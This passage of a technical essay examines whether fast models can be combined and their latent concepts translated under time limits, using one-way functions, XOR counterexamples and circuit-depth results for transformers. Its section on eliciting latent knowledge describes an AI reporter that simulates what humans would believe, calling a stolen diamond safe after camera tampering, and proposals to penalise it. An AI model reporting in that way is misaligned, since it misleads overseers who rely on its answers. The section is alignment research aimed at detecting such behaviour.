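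Lee and Romashchenko prove a chain rule of this mixed kind with no assumptions. If a fast program prints x and y together, then there are programs that recognise x, and y given x, whose combined length is hardly greater, provided that they may use random bits and lucky guesses. A lucky guess is extra information that doesn't count towards the program's length but that the program must be able to check. Deriving the ordinary rule from this result would require converting programs that recognise a string into programs that print it, which they show is possible in general only if P = NP.

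Goldberg and colleagues study nKt, a measure based on programs that print strings and may guess. Each guess must lead the program to print x or report failure, and at least one must lead it to print x. Such a program can invert a one-way function f, because given f(x) it can guess x and check the guess. Goldberg and colleagues prove that the chain rule holds for randomized versions of nKt on most pairs that any fast random process produces. The error is logarithmic if the programs share their random bits, and about log³ n if each uses its own.

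That suggests typical pairs break the rule under ordinary time limits only because finding an answer is harder than checking it. The rule probably fails for some pairs for nKt too. If it held for every pair with a logarithmic error, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes of problems that starts with P and NP, each containing the one before, would stop growing at its third level. Most complexity theorists believe it never stops.

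A proof that the chain rule holds for the randomized versions, even with an error of a power of log n, would imply that some problems in NP have no fast randomized algorithm, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Goldberg and colleagues also show that any such proof would have to use techniques that don't relativize, meaning that they stop working when all programs can consult the same arbitrary source of answers.

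Ronneburger's construction doesn't settle the question either. Ruling out a candidate string requires checking whether a guessing program ever prints anything else, and checking all the guesses can take doubly exponential time. Goldberg and colleagues do prove that the chain rule for nKt fails by more than any power of log n if every description may also use a third string. As of October 2026, it was still open whether the rule fails without that string, and the original question about K^t was also open.

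## Can two fast models still be combined into one fast model?

If one-way functions exist, two fast models cannot always be combined into one fast model. Even when both models are as short as possible and fast programs can compute both intermediate strings from the data, every fast program that starts with both strings may be up to 50 percent too long.

### Which steps fail under a deadline?

*Toward Interoperability of Minimal Programs* draws four conclusions, each of which relies on one half of the chain rule. What follows is how well each conclusion holds when K^t replaces K.

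| Conclusion | Half of the chain rule | With a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S₁ and the data together cost no more than the data | easy | holds, though running times add up |
| S₁ costs almost nothing given the data | hard | can fail |
| S₁, S₂ and the data together cost no more than the data | easy | holds if S₁ and S₂ are cheap given the data |
| S₁ and S₂ can come first, with the data generated from them | hard | can fail |

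The two large primes from the previous section show how an intermediate string can be hard to compute from the data. If the data are the primes' product N, a model can start with the primes and multiply them. This model is fast and about as short as possible, but nobody knows a quick way to recover the primes from N.

That can be enough to stop two models from combining. Suppose P and Q are two ways of scrambling n-bit strings, and the data D equal both P(a) and Q(b). One model computes D from a, the other computes it from b, and each takes n bits. A combined program has to produce both a and b. If n + d bits were enough for most D, a random program of that length would print a matching pair with probability about 2^(−d). Cryptographers have candidates for claw-free pairs, which are pairs of functions for which no fast method finds a match. For such a pair, d has to be larger than any multiple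 of log n.

We can rule this case out by requiring a short, fast program that computes each intermediate string from the data. This seems a fair requirement for a concept, since people can usually tell from their observations whether a concept they use applies. With this requirement, everything in the table holds except the last line, where the order changes. But two models can meet the requirement and still fail to combine.

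### Two fast models that don't combine

Let the data be two strings, a and b, of n coin flips each. Let P be a one-way permutation of n-bit strings, so each output comes from exactly one input. The XOR of two strings has a 1 in each position where they differ and a 0 where they agree.

Model 1 starts with S₁ = a, and its last stage supplies b.

Model 2 starts with S₂ = a XOR P(b). Its last stage also supplies b, then calculates P(b) and XORs it with S₂, which recovers a.

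For example, let a be 1010 and b be 0110, and suppose P turns 0110 into 1101. Then S₂ is 1010 XOR 1101, or 0111. Someone who has S₂ and b can apply P to b to get 1101, then XOR that with S₂ to get 1010, which is a.

Both models are fast and take about 2n bits, the minimum for 2n coin flips. Both intermediate strings are quick to compute from the data, since S₁ is the first half and S₂ takes one use of P. The two strings are also independent, because P(b) is as random as b, and XORing a with it therefore produces a string that contains no information about a.

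Describing S₁ and S₂ together therefore takes 2n bits, which leaves no bits for the last stage of a combined program. With unlimited time, that stage needs none, because it can calculate S₁ XOR S₂, which is P(b), and then try every possible b until one fits. The small example has only 16 strings to try. For long strings, a program with a deadline can't try them all, so it needs extra bits to recover b.

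For every constant c, the combined program needs more than c log n extra bits once n is large enough. To prove this, suppose d extra bits were enough for at least half of all pairs (a, b). An attacker could then try to invert P on an output y by picking a random a, giving S₁ = a and S₂ = a XOR y to a random program of at most d bits, and stopping the program at the deadline. There are fewer than 2^(d+1) such programs, and for half of all pairs at least one of them prints b. The attack therefore succeeds with probability at least 2^(−d−2). If d were c log n, this would be 1/(4n^c), which is too high for a one-way function.

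The proof works for any polynomial time limit, so the combined program still fails even if it is allowed t² or t¹⁰ steps when the original models took only t.

The number of extra bits needed is essentially K^t(b|P(b)). *One-Way Functions Using Algorithmic and Classical Information Theories* studies the average of this quantity over all inputs. It proves that some conditions on the average imply that a function is at least weakly one-way, meaning that every fast method for inverting it fails on a noticeable share of inputs. It also proves that the average must meet certain constraints if the function is strongly one-way.

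### How much longer is the combined program?

The answer depends on how hard P is to invert. Suppose no method of inverting P is faster than trying inputs one after another. Let n be 256, and suppose the programming language includes P as a built-in function, so that P's code adds nothing to a program's length.

If one use of P takes 2^10 steps and the deadline is 2^30 steps, or about a second, the last stage has time to test 2^20 candidates. It can find 20 of b's 256 bits by search, so it needs only about 236 bits. It can't manage with noticeably fewer. If d bits were enough, an attacker could invert P by running every program of up to d bits for 2^30 steps each, which takes about 2^(d+31) steps in total. Trying every input takes 2^266 steps, so if no attack is much faster than that, d has to be at least about 235.

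| Program | Intermediate strings | Last stage | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 or Model 2 | 256 | 256 | 512 |
| Combined, unlimited time | 512 | 0 | 512 |
| Combined, one second | 512 | about 236 | about 748 |
| Combined, no time to search | 512 | 256 | 768 |

In a real programming language, the code for P might take a few thousand bits, more than everything in the table. But data made of a thousand such blocks would take 512,000 bits and the combined program up to 768,000, so the code would be a small fraction of the total.

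A program of 768 bits can generate S₁ and S₂, ignore S₂, and supply b. Some commenters on Wentworth's post suspected that his combined program might do this. They were wrong for independent strings and unlimited time, because such a program is much too long. Here, though, no fast program can be much shorter.

A fast program of 512 bits can still print S₁, S₂ and the data. It starts with a and b and calculates S₂ from them. But it doesn't use S₂, Model 2's concept, to generate the data.

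No other pair of models can do much worse than the XOR example, as long as short, fast programs can compute both intermediate strings, S₁ and S₂, from the data. Let L be the length of the shortest fast program for the data, and ignore small changes in the deadline. A combined program can generate S₁ and S₂ separately and then finish from S₂ alone, which makes it K^t(S₁) bits too long. Alternatively, it can describe both strings together in at most L bits, because a program for the data can compute them, and then finish from S₁ alone in another L − K^t(S₁) bits, which makes it at most L − K^t(S₁) bits too long. One of these two excesses is at most L/2, so the combined program never has to be more than 50 percent too long. With a perfectly hard P, the XOR example reaches that limit, apart from the few bits that search can save.

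### The cost of search

In the XOR example, P(b) determines b and also gives us a quick way to check a guess. When m bits are missing and we can check guesses, finding the bits takes up to 2^m trials. At a million trials a second, which matches the speeds above, this takes:

| Missing bits | Trials | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | about a million | 1 second |
| 40 | about a trillion | 12 days |
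| 60 | about 10^18 | 35,000 years |
| 256 | about 10^77 | more than 10^63 years |

Each doubling of the deadline shortens the combined program by one bit. A computer a million times faster would shorten it by only 20 bits, so the combined program for n = 256 would still be about 728 bits long instead of 512.

If only 20 bits are missing, combining works as well with a deadline of a few seconds as it does with unlimited time. The same goes for data with a thousand blocks if each block has its own 20 missing bits and its own check, because a thousand separate searches take only a thousand times as long as one. If the only check covers all the blocks together, the program has to find all 20,000 bits at once.

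Using Levin's measure Kt doesn't avoid the overhead. Kt rises by about the same amount whether the program searches for all 256 bits, which takes about 2^266 steps and adds 266 bits to Kt, or contains b, which makes the program 256 bits longer.

### When does combining survive?

The simplest case in which two fast models combine into one fast model is data that splits into separate parts. Suppose the data is three strings of coin flips, a, b and c. One model starts with a and then supplies b and c, while another starts with b and then supplies a and c. The combined program generates a and b and then supplies c, so it is as short as the originals, and it is just as fast because nothing has to run backwards.

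The parts can also overlap or mix, provided that we can undo the mixing quickly. If S₂ were a XOR b, the last stage could recover b from S₁ and S₂ with a single XOR. More generally, if each bit of S₁ and S₂ is the XOR of data bits chosen by a simple rule, the two strings give a system of linear equations for the data. The last stage can solve the equations by elimination and supply only the bits they leave undetermined. Solving 512 equations in 512 unknowns takes roughly 512³ steps, or about 130 million.

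If the intermediate strings are short, a fast combined program needs few extra bits, whatever the structure. In the earlier example, a physics library and an agent library each take a million bits of a ten-million-bit model. If both libraries met the deadline, a fast combined program would need at most a million extra bits, or 10 percent of the model's length. However, the program that guarantees this limit generates one of the libraries and then ignores it.

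Two fast models can also be combined into one fast model, at least for typical data, if one-way functions do not exist. The chain rule then holds on average for strings that a fast random process produces. Hirahara and colleagues proved a version of it in 2023 for pK^t, the measure with public random bits. In their version, the deadline t is the same on both sides of the inequality, as long as t is at least some polynomial that depends on the process. Each use of the rule adds log t bits of slack, which is 30 bits for a deadline of 2^30 steps.

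Versions of the rule that cover every pair of strings need stronger assumptions, and each use lengthens the deadline from t to p(t), where p is some polynomial. Wentworth's argument uses the hard side twice in a row. Suppose p squares the deadline and a computer runs a billion steps a second. A deadline of 2^30 steps (about a second) would become 2^60 steps (about 37 years) after one use and 2^120 steps after two, which would take far longer than the age of the universe.

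For typical data, we can avoid repeated losses by running Wentworth's argument with no time limit and converting only its conclusion. This works because, if one-way functions don't exist, time limits hardly change the length of the shortest program for a typical string, or for one typical string given another. The 2024 paper by Hirahara and colleagues shows this to within a logarithmic error for rK^t, the measure with private random bits. We then convert only K(S₁,S₂) and K(D|S₁,S₂), once each. The random process must produce the intermediate strings along with the data. It does so if the same two fast procedures compute those strings from every sample.

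In that world we could also find the combined program's last stage. The same paper gives a fast algorithm that, for a typical pair of strings, finds a near-shortest fast program that computes one from the other. The last stage is the program it finds for computing the data from S₁ and S₂.

For a single file that comes from no known process, the 2024 paper has a version of the rule that depends on computational depth. If the two strings together have a depth of α bits, the deadline grows from t to (2^α t)^c and the error is c(log t + α), for some constant c. Twenty bits of depth multiply the time by about a million before we raise it to the power c.

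Fast models can be combined on average exactly when one-way functions do not exist. If one-way functions do exist, the XOR example is a typical output of a fast random process, because generating it takes only 2n coin flips and one use of P.

### What if someone breaks P?

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, list factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems as the best-known sources of candidate one-way functions. They note that a quantum computer could break many of the classic candidates, such as those based on factoring and discrete logarithms. Other methods may break some candidates before quantum computers do. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US security officials said on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread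 threat. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects new algorithms to break some deployed systems.

If someone breaks P, we can replace it with another function. Levin even constructed a function that is one-way if any function is. As Liu and Pass describe it, the function treats a short part of its input as a program and runs that program on the rest, so if a one-way function exists, a small share of inputs go through it. Standard methods can strengthen Levin's function. It isn't a permutation, so several inputs may share an output and b may take some bits to describe even with unlimited time, but the time limit still adds more than any multiple of log n. Removing the counterexample would therefore take a proof that no one-way functions exist, not just breaking the ones we use.

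Aaronson also feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would not settle whether fast models can be combined, because some problems could still be easy on typical inputs despite being hard in the worst case, or hard on typical inputs but useless for cryptography. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* describes both as open possibilities. A proof that P = NP would show that fast models can be combined, since the chain rule would then hold for every pair of strings.

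One-way functions also affect whether we can check that a model is a best compressor. Liu and Pass prove that one-way functions exist exactly when every fast algorithm gets K^t wrong for a noticeable share of random strings. So a fast algorithm can calculate K^t for nearly all random strings if and only if fast models can be combined on average.

### Are natural data ever like this?

One objection is that nobody designed the weather or human speech to work like a cipher, so combining two fast models into one might work for all the data people care about.

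But restricting the theorem to natural data is not enough. We would also have to restrict the models, because the data in the counterexample are plain coin flips and only Model 2 contains any cryptography. Natural data contain plenty of similar randomness. A raw photograph from an ordinary camera, for instance, has millions of bits of sensor noise. We can take 512 of those bits as a and b, leave the rest of the photograph alone, and add S₁ to one good model of it and S₂ to another.

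## Can one model's concepts still be translated quickly into another's?

When computation time is limited, the translation theorem for programs fails if one-way functions exist. The probabilistic theorem stays true because it doesn't involve computation, but the function it guarantees may take longer than the age of the universe to calculate. Translation is still fast when Bob can quickly produce an example of what his latent describes and Alice can quickly recognise her own latent in that example.

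### A recipe and a taste

Suppose the bartender's latent is a recipe s of n coin flips, and the customer's latent is the taste f(s). Here f is a one-way permutation of n-bit strings. In the simplest case, the two glasses contain only this taste, so x₁ = x₂ = f(s).

The recipe s meets both conditions of the theorem. It meets the mediation condition because a program of about n bits can store s, apply f and quickly print both glasses, and no program can be much shorter, since f(s) is as random as s. It meets the redundancy condition because the same program is also nearly the shortest for either glass alone. The taste f(s) meets both conditions too, since a program can store it and copy it.

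With unlimited time, the theorem therefore gives short programs in both directions. A program can get from the recipe to the taste by applying f once. Getting from the taste back to the recipe takes an exhaustive search, and the same argument as for combining shows that no short program can do it under a deadline. With the same 256-bit strings and one-second deadline, the translating program would have to contain about 236 bits of help for each recipe, nearly as many as the recipe itself.

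Giving each glass 500 random bits of its own changes nothing. The conditions still hold, and the recipe is still out of reach.

With limited computation time, the proof fails at the redundancy step. The condition only requires a decoder, a program that computes each glass from the latent. With unlimited time, the hard side of the chain rule guarantees that there is also an encoder, a program that computes the latent from each glass. With a time limit, there can be a decoder that finishes in time but no encoder that does.

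We could instead require a short, fast encoder for each glass, which would disqualify the recipe. But this requirement alone doesn't repair the proof, which uses the hard side again when it subtracts the latent's bits from the description of each glass. If one-way functions don't exist, the theorem holds for typical strings from a fast random process that also produces the latents. As with combining, we can run the proof without a time limit and convert only its conclusion.

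### Generate an example, then encode it

The same example works for probabilities. Let both observables and Bob's latent be f(s), and let Alice's latent be s. Alice's latent is an exact natural latent and an exact function of Bob's, but that function is the inverse of f, which nobody can calculate quickly. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and they add that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

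Bob's latent can be translated quickly into Alice's if two programs are fast. One is Bob's decoder for X₁, which takes a value of his latent and some random bits and produces a sample of X₁ with the right probabilities. The other is Alice's encoder e₁, which computes her latent from X₁. The translation runs Bob's decoder to generate a sample, then runs Alice's encoder on that sample.

In the exact case, any example that Bob's decoder can produce from a value of his latent gives the right answer, even if the example is unlikely. By the probabilistic theorem, each value of Bob's latent corresponds to a single value of Alice's, so every X₁ decoded from that value has the same encoding under Alice's model.

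The translation takes only as long as running the decoder and the encoder. If Bob's latent is 300 bits long, the translation uses one example instead of a table with 2^300 entries.

Either program can be the obstacle:

| Both observables | Bob's latent | Alice's latent | Slow part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f(s) | s | f(s) | none |
| f(s) | f(s) | s | Alice's encoder |
| s | f(s) | s | Bob's decoder |

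Translation can sometimes skip Bob's decoder, because a more direct method may exist. If Bob records a temperature in Celsius and Alice uses Fahrenheit, converting between them doesn't require simulating a gas. But Alice needs fast encoders if she wants a guarantee that covers every Bob with a fast decoder, because Bob may use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Translating his latent then means encoding that observation.

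### How often is the translation wrong?

Suppose Alice's encoders disagree on a real pair of observations with probability d, and Bob's latent is still an exact mediator. Let Y₁ be his generated example. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and Y₁ have the same distribution and each is independent of X₂. The pair (Y₁, X₂) therefore has the same distribution as the real pair, so the translation e₁(Y₁) differs from e₂(X₂), Alice's reading of the second observation, with probability exactly d. Since e₂(X₂) also differs from e₁(X₁), her reading of the first, with probability d, the translation differs from e₁(X₁) with probability at most 2d.

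In the example of Carol's coin, Bob's latent is the coin's bias and Alice's is the majority of 1,000 flips. Bob simulates 1,000 flips with the given bias and reports the majority. His error rate is about 1.8 percent, which is how often two batches with the same bias have different majorities. Checking whether the bias is above one half would give a slightly lower error rate of 1.3 percent, because a single simulated batch adds randomness of its own. He could remove most of the difference by simulating many batches and reporting the most common result.

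If Bob's latent is only an approximate mediator, we need one more term. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, converts the leftover dependence from bits into a probability:

Pr[e₁(Y₁) ≠ e₂(X₂)] ≤ d + 0.59 √I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

A mediation error of 0.01 bits adds at most 6 percentage points, and an error of 0.0001 bits adds at most 0.6. If the decoder is also imperfect, we add its largest error in the probability of any event.

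Measuring errors as probabilities avoids a difficulty with the original bound. In the earlier example of two archives with million-bit files, a 1 percent disagreement about whether the files matched left 10,000 bits of conditional entropy. When errors are measured as probabilities, the same disagreement adds one percentage point to the error.

The argument also works for approximate agreement, which suits quantities like temperature, where two good estimates nearly always differ in some decimal place. If we count the encoders as disagreeing only when they differ by more than a tenth of a degree, the translation will be within a tenth of a degree as often as the two encoders are. With 1,000 flips in each batch, for example, there is less than a 0.2 percent chance that the two observed frequencies of heads differ by more than 7 percentage points, so Bob's simulated frequency is within 7 points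 of Alice's at least 99.8 percent of the time. Allowing this tolerance avoids the rounding problem that keeps the exact bias from being a natural latent.

### When observations only look independent

Exact independence can be too strict a requirement for Bob's latent. Suppose two frames of a computer-animated film show the same red bicycle and have nothing else in common except the source of their artificial film grain. One pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed produces the grain for both, using the first million bits of its output for one frame and the next million for the other. Bob's latent is the colour of the bicycle.

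Strictly, this latent is a poor mediator. Someone with unlimited time could find the seed from the first frame and predict the grain in the second, so the frames share 256 bits of information that the colour doesn't explain. Wentworth and Lorell's bound then allows an error of 256 bits, far more than it takes to name a colour. An exact natural latent would have to include the seed, even though nobody could extract it in practice.

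Cryptography offers a weaker condition than independence. In *A Counterexample to the Chain Rule for Conditional HILL Entropy*, Krenn, Pietrzak and Wadia call two distributions (ε, s)-close if no circuit of size at most s can tell them apart with an advantage of more than ε. The advantage is the difference between the probabilities that the circuit outputs "yes" on the two distributions. For translation, we require the real pair (X₁, X₂) to be (ε, s)-close to the pair (Y₁, X₂), in which Bob's decoder has replaced the first observation. This means that no fast test, here a circuit of size at most s, can tell the pairs apart with an advantage of more than ε.

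If Alice's encoders are fast, the theorem survives. Consider the test that runs both encoders and answers "yes" if they disagree. On real pairs it answers "yes" with probability d. It is a fast test, so on the replaced pairs it can answer "yes" with probability at most d + ε. But a disagreement on a replaced pair is exactly a translation error, so

Pr[e₁(Y₁) ≠ e₂(X₂)] ≤ d + ε.

The proof requires neither search nor a chain rule. It still holds if Bob's decoder has flaws, as long as fast tests can't detect them. In the film, Bob can generate a new frame with a red bicycle and fresh random grain. If the generator is secure, ε is negligible and Alice will see a red bicycle. So limiting computation changes which latents count as natural, because the colour now qualifies without the seed.

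Quick translation depends on Alice's encoders being fast. Suppose a one-to-one function f has a hard-core bit p(r), which is easy to calculate from r but which no fast method can guess from f(r) noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Let Alice's latent be a random bit m. Choose two random strings r₁ and r₂, and let each observable consist of f(rᵢ) and p(rᵢ) XOR m. Each observable determines m, because f(rᵢ) determines rᵢ and so p(rᵢ). But no fast test can detect that the two observables are related.

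Bob can therefore leave his latent blank and still satisfy the weaker condition. A blank latent contains no information about m, so any translation from it is wrong half the time. The theorem doesn't cover this case because Alice's encoders would have to invert f.

### Usable information

Several published measures of information take an observer's limits into account, and it would be convenient if one of them came with a translation theorem. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of predictors that an observer may use. The uncertainty H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average number of bits by which any predictor in V falls short of certainty when it predicts Y from X. The V-information from X to Y is the amount by which X lowers that uncertainty:

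I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, the quantity is proportional to the share of variance that linear regression explains.

Processing data can increase V-information. An encrypted message contains almost no usable information about its subject for a reader who can't break the cipher, and decrypting it creates some. V-information is also asymmetric. Xu and colleagues point out that if V contains all polynomial-time functions and f is a one-way function, s contains far more usable information about f(s) than f(s) does about s.

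That last point depends on whether a predictor has to produce an answer or only state the probability of a proposed one. If it only has to state probabilities, then given f(s) it could assign probability 1 to any string that f maps to f(s) and 0 to every other string. It would predict s perfectly without being able to produce it. Finzi and colleagues' theory rules this out by requiring a model both to evaluate probabilities and to generate samples within the time limit. Translation needs the same requirement because Bob has to produce an example.

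For linear predictors, we can prove a translation theorem in a few lines. Suppose that once a linear predictor has Bob's latent, X₁ gives it no further usable information about X₂. If we subtract from X₁ and X₂ whatever a linear predictor can predict from Bob's latent, the two remainders are uncorrelated. Suppose also that Alice can calculate her latent, a single number, as a weighted sum of the entries of X₁ alone or of X₂ alone. After the same subtraction, what remains of her latent is a weighted sum of the entries of either remainder, so it is uncorrelated with itself. Its variance is therefore zero, and Alice's latent is an exact linear function of Bob's.

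This proof doesn't extend to every set of predictors. Let X₁ be f(r) and X₂ be r, where f is hard to invert, and let Alice's latent be f(r), which she can compute quickly from either variable. A fast predictor that has to generate samples learns almost nothing about X₂ from X₁, so a blank latent looks like a good mediator in that direction. But a fast test can detect the connection by applying f to X₂ and comparing the result with X₁. For translation, it is therefore safer to judge latents by what fast tests can detect than by what fast predictors can predict.

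The closest published result is about stitching, which connects the early layers of one neural network to the later layers of another through an adapter. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that, for a fixed task and set of permitted adapters, the performance lost by stitching equals the usable information about the task that the replaced representation has beyond its replacement. If neither representation has any such information beyond the other, perfect adapters exist in both directions. This identifies when a translator exists within the permitted set, but it doesn't derive one from mediation and redundancy. A perfect adapter only has to preserve what the task uses, so two networks can have perfect adapters in both directions while differing on everything else.

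### Computational entropy

Cryptographers measure how random a distribution looks with HILL entropy, named after the initials of Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby. A distribution has k bits of HILL entropy if no fast test can tell it apart from some distribution in which every value has probability at most 2^(−k). The output of a good pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed can therefore have a million bits of HILL entropy.

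Krenn and colleagues prove that, if one-way permutations exist, this entropy can fall from about 3n bits to less than 1.7n when an observer who already has some information learns one more bit. We might have expected a drop of at most one bit.

Their construction begins with 3n random strings. In 2n of them the hard-core bit equals b, and in the other n it is the opposite. The observer sees only the results of applying a one-way permutation to the strings, sorted alphabetically. The observer is then shown 1.5n of the original strings, including all n from the smaller group and n/2 from the larger. An observer who doesn't know b can't distinguish this from a selection of n strings from the larger group and n/2 from the smaller, and there are about 2^(3n) selections of that kind. An observer who learns b can tell which group is which, which leaves only about 2^(1.6n) possible selections.

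A proof of the translation theorem that adds and subtracts entropies can't simply substitute conditional HILL entropy for them. Krenn and colleagues list several variants that do satisfy a chain rule, and some other computational entropies do too. In the known rules, though, the quality of the entropy usually gets exponentially worse as the newly learned string gets longer. Such a rule might work for a latent of a few bits, but it would be of little use for a library of a million bits.

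### Epiplexity

An observer with limited computation time can describe data using a model plus the information the model leaves out. In the shortest such description, epiplexity is the length of the model and time-bounded entropy is the length of the rest. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way permutations exist, total time-bounded entropy depends on the order of prediction. For such a permutation f, the total is higher when predicting f(s) and then s than when predicting s and then f(s), by an amount that grows faster than log n.

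They also trained neural networks on Rule 30, which updates each cell in a row according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Researchers believe that many steps of Rule 30 are hard to reverse. A network trained to predict the row eight steps later reached the lowest possible loss, but one trained to recover the earlier row from the later one did not, and its loss stayed above the minimum as the rows grew longer. In another experiment, a network had to predict the outcome of four steps with h bits of the starting row hidden. The computation it needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network were trying all 2^h possibilities.

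Epiplexity measures how much structure a computationally limited observer can learn but doesn't identify that structure, so two models could each contain ten million bits of it and have no concept in common. Finzi and colleagues suggest that limited observers may have their own version of sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep everything the data reveal about some unknown quantity. Such a version would come closer to a theory of latents. No published theorem seems to derive fast translation from mediation and redundancy for V-information, HILL entropy or epiplexity.

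### Does a time penalty favour the right translator?

So far a time limit has been an obstacle to translation. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider whether it could help. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera, the forecast could still show the diamond in place. The predictor's internal variables would have to reflect the tampering. The aim is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening.

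Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. They want the reporter to be a direct translator, which calculates the human's variables from the predictor's. For example, the human may have one variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor has a separate variable for each point in space, describing what is there. The translator would search those points for the diamond and report whether it is in the vault.

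The worry is that training will produce a human simulator, a reporter that predicts what a person would believe after watching the forecast video. If people label the training examples correctly, this reporter and the intended one give the same answers on them, so training may produce either one.

The human simulator is the fast method described earlier in this section. It generates an observation from the predictor's latents, then encodes that observation the way a human would. This gives the right answer when the human's concept is redundant, meaning that people can work it out from what they observe. The diamond's presence is not redundant if someone can tamper with the camera, so the translation theorem gives no guarantee here, and training has to favour the direct translator in some other way.

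One proposal is to penalise the reporter for computation time. A simulator has to run inference through the human's whole model of the world to answer even one question, while a direct translator might only need to look up a few variables. The penalty would favour the faster of two reporters that do equally well in training.

The translator's work can grow with the size of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10^13 variables, most of which matter to almost any question. At a billion steps a second, spending one step on each variable would take nearly three hours. If inference in the human's model is manageable, the simulator's running time doesn't grow this way, so the penalty selects the simulator when the predictor is large enough.

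The translator has one lasting advantage, which is that it can reuse the inference the predictor has already done. This could be decisive if the human's inference problems were hard enough. The real world contains hard ones, such as working out the message behind an encrypted text. But the simulator only has to do well on the training questions, and an encrypted text might defeat the translator too. The training set would need questions that take a lot of computation to answer by simulation, and for which translating takes less computation than any other shortcut. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether someone could design such a set, but they consider this counterexample more hopeful than the ones to their earlier proposals.

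They also consider penalising the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it uses. The predictor may work out that a thief has taken the diamond long before it finishes the video, so an honest reporter could answer early, while a simulator would seem to need the finished video. But suppose a careful thief rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has worked out the rigging, it is clear that the human will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops at whichever conclusion it reaches first will answer that the diamond is safe.

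Another proposal is to check whether the reporter's answers to different inputs are consistent with each other. A simulator that treats each video separately might contradict itself, but a more elaborate one could aim for answers that look consistent to a human. The computation this takes may depend mostly on the human's model. If so, simulation would again take less computation than translation when the predictor is large enough. Christiano and colleagues conclude that penalties on computation time give direct translation a real advantage but don't solve the problem by themselves.

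Another idea was to identify the simulator by how useful it is for predicting people. But according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, if simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, a scrambled simulator would be too. The scrambled simulator could do badly on the extra tests of predicting people, and unscrambling it could be much harder than learning to predict people from scratch.

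## What kind of programs do trained networks implement, and do the guarantees cover them?

A deadline limits the total number of steps a program may take. Trained neural networks also have a limit on how many steps can happen one after another. A large language model does billions of multiplications to produce its next word, but it does most of them in parallel. Whether the guarantees cover such networks depends on what a program can do within the limit on sequential steps, and on whether training produces programs that are close to the shortest.

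### Circuit depth

A circuit is made of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that turn input bits into output bits without any loops. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, which is the time the calculation takes if gates can work in parallel. To find out whether the number of 1s among 1,024 bits is odd, we can XOR the first two bits, XOR the result with the third bit, and so on, which takes 1,023 steps in a row. Or we can XOR the bits in pairs, then XOR the results in pairs, and repeat until one bit is left, which takes ten rounds.

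A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits a text into short pieces called tokens and represents each token by a list of numbers. Each layer updates all the lists in parallel, using the lists that the previous layer produced. A network with 32 layers therefore makes 32 rounds of updates whether the text has ten tokens or a hundred thousand, although a longer text requires more parallel work in each round. One run through all the layers is called a pass, and it produces one new token. Training is fast because the network can process every position in a text at the same time.

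Complexity theorists group problems by the kind of circuit that can solve them. In the four classes below, the number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the input length n.

| Class | Depth | Gates | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NC0 | fixed | at most two inputs each | Do the third and fourth bits differ? |
| AC0 | fixed | AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Are all n bits 1? |
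| TC0 | fixed | the same, plus majority gates | Are more than half of the bits 1? |
| NC1 | proportional to log n | at most two inputs each | Do n shuffles return five cards to their original order? |

In NC0, each output bit can depend on only a fixed number of input bits. TC0 circuits can count because they have majority gates. Each class contains the ones above it, and most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that it was still open in August 2026 whether TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

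*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a single pass through a transformer on an input of n tokens can solve only problems in TC0, if the network stores each number with about log n bits of precision. Each layer takes averages over up to n tokens, which a circuit with majority gates can do in fixed depth, and the number of layers is also fixed. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any real network uses. If the precision stays fixed as the input grows, a single pass can solve only problems in AC0.

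### Loops and written-out reasoning

A wider network is still limited to TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that transformers with logarithmic precision can solve exactly the problems in TC0 when their input ends with many filler tokens, which give the network polynomially more room for parallel work.

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times. Svete and colleagues show that a padded transformer can solve every problem in TC1 if the number of repetitions grows with log n, where n is the input length. TC1 allows circuits with majority gates and depth proportional to log n. With a fixed number of repetitions, the transformer can solve only problems in TC0.

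Most language models get extra sequential steps another way, by writing out intermediate results. Each new token takes another pass, in which the model can read everything it has written so far. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, a transformer that writes about log n tokens before answering is still limited to TC0. One that can write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, at least with an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens.

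The earlier results about deadlines therefore apply to a model that reasons in writing. A single pass has a tighter limit, and some translations that are easy under a deadline may be impossible in one pass.

### Five shuffled cards

Suppose a dealer lays five cards face down and calls out n random shuffles. The data are these calls, each of which takes log₂ 120, or about 6.9, bits to record because five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways.

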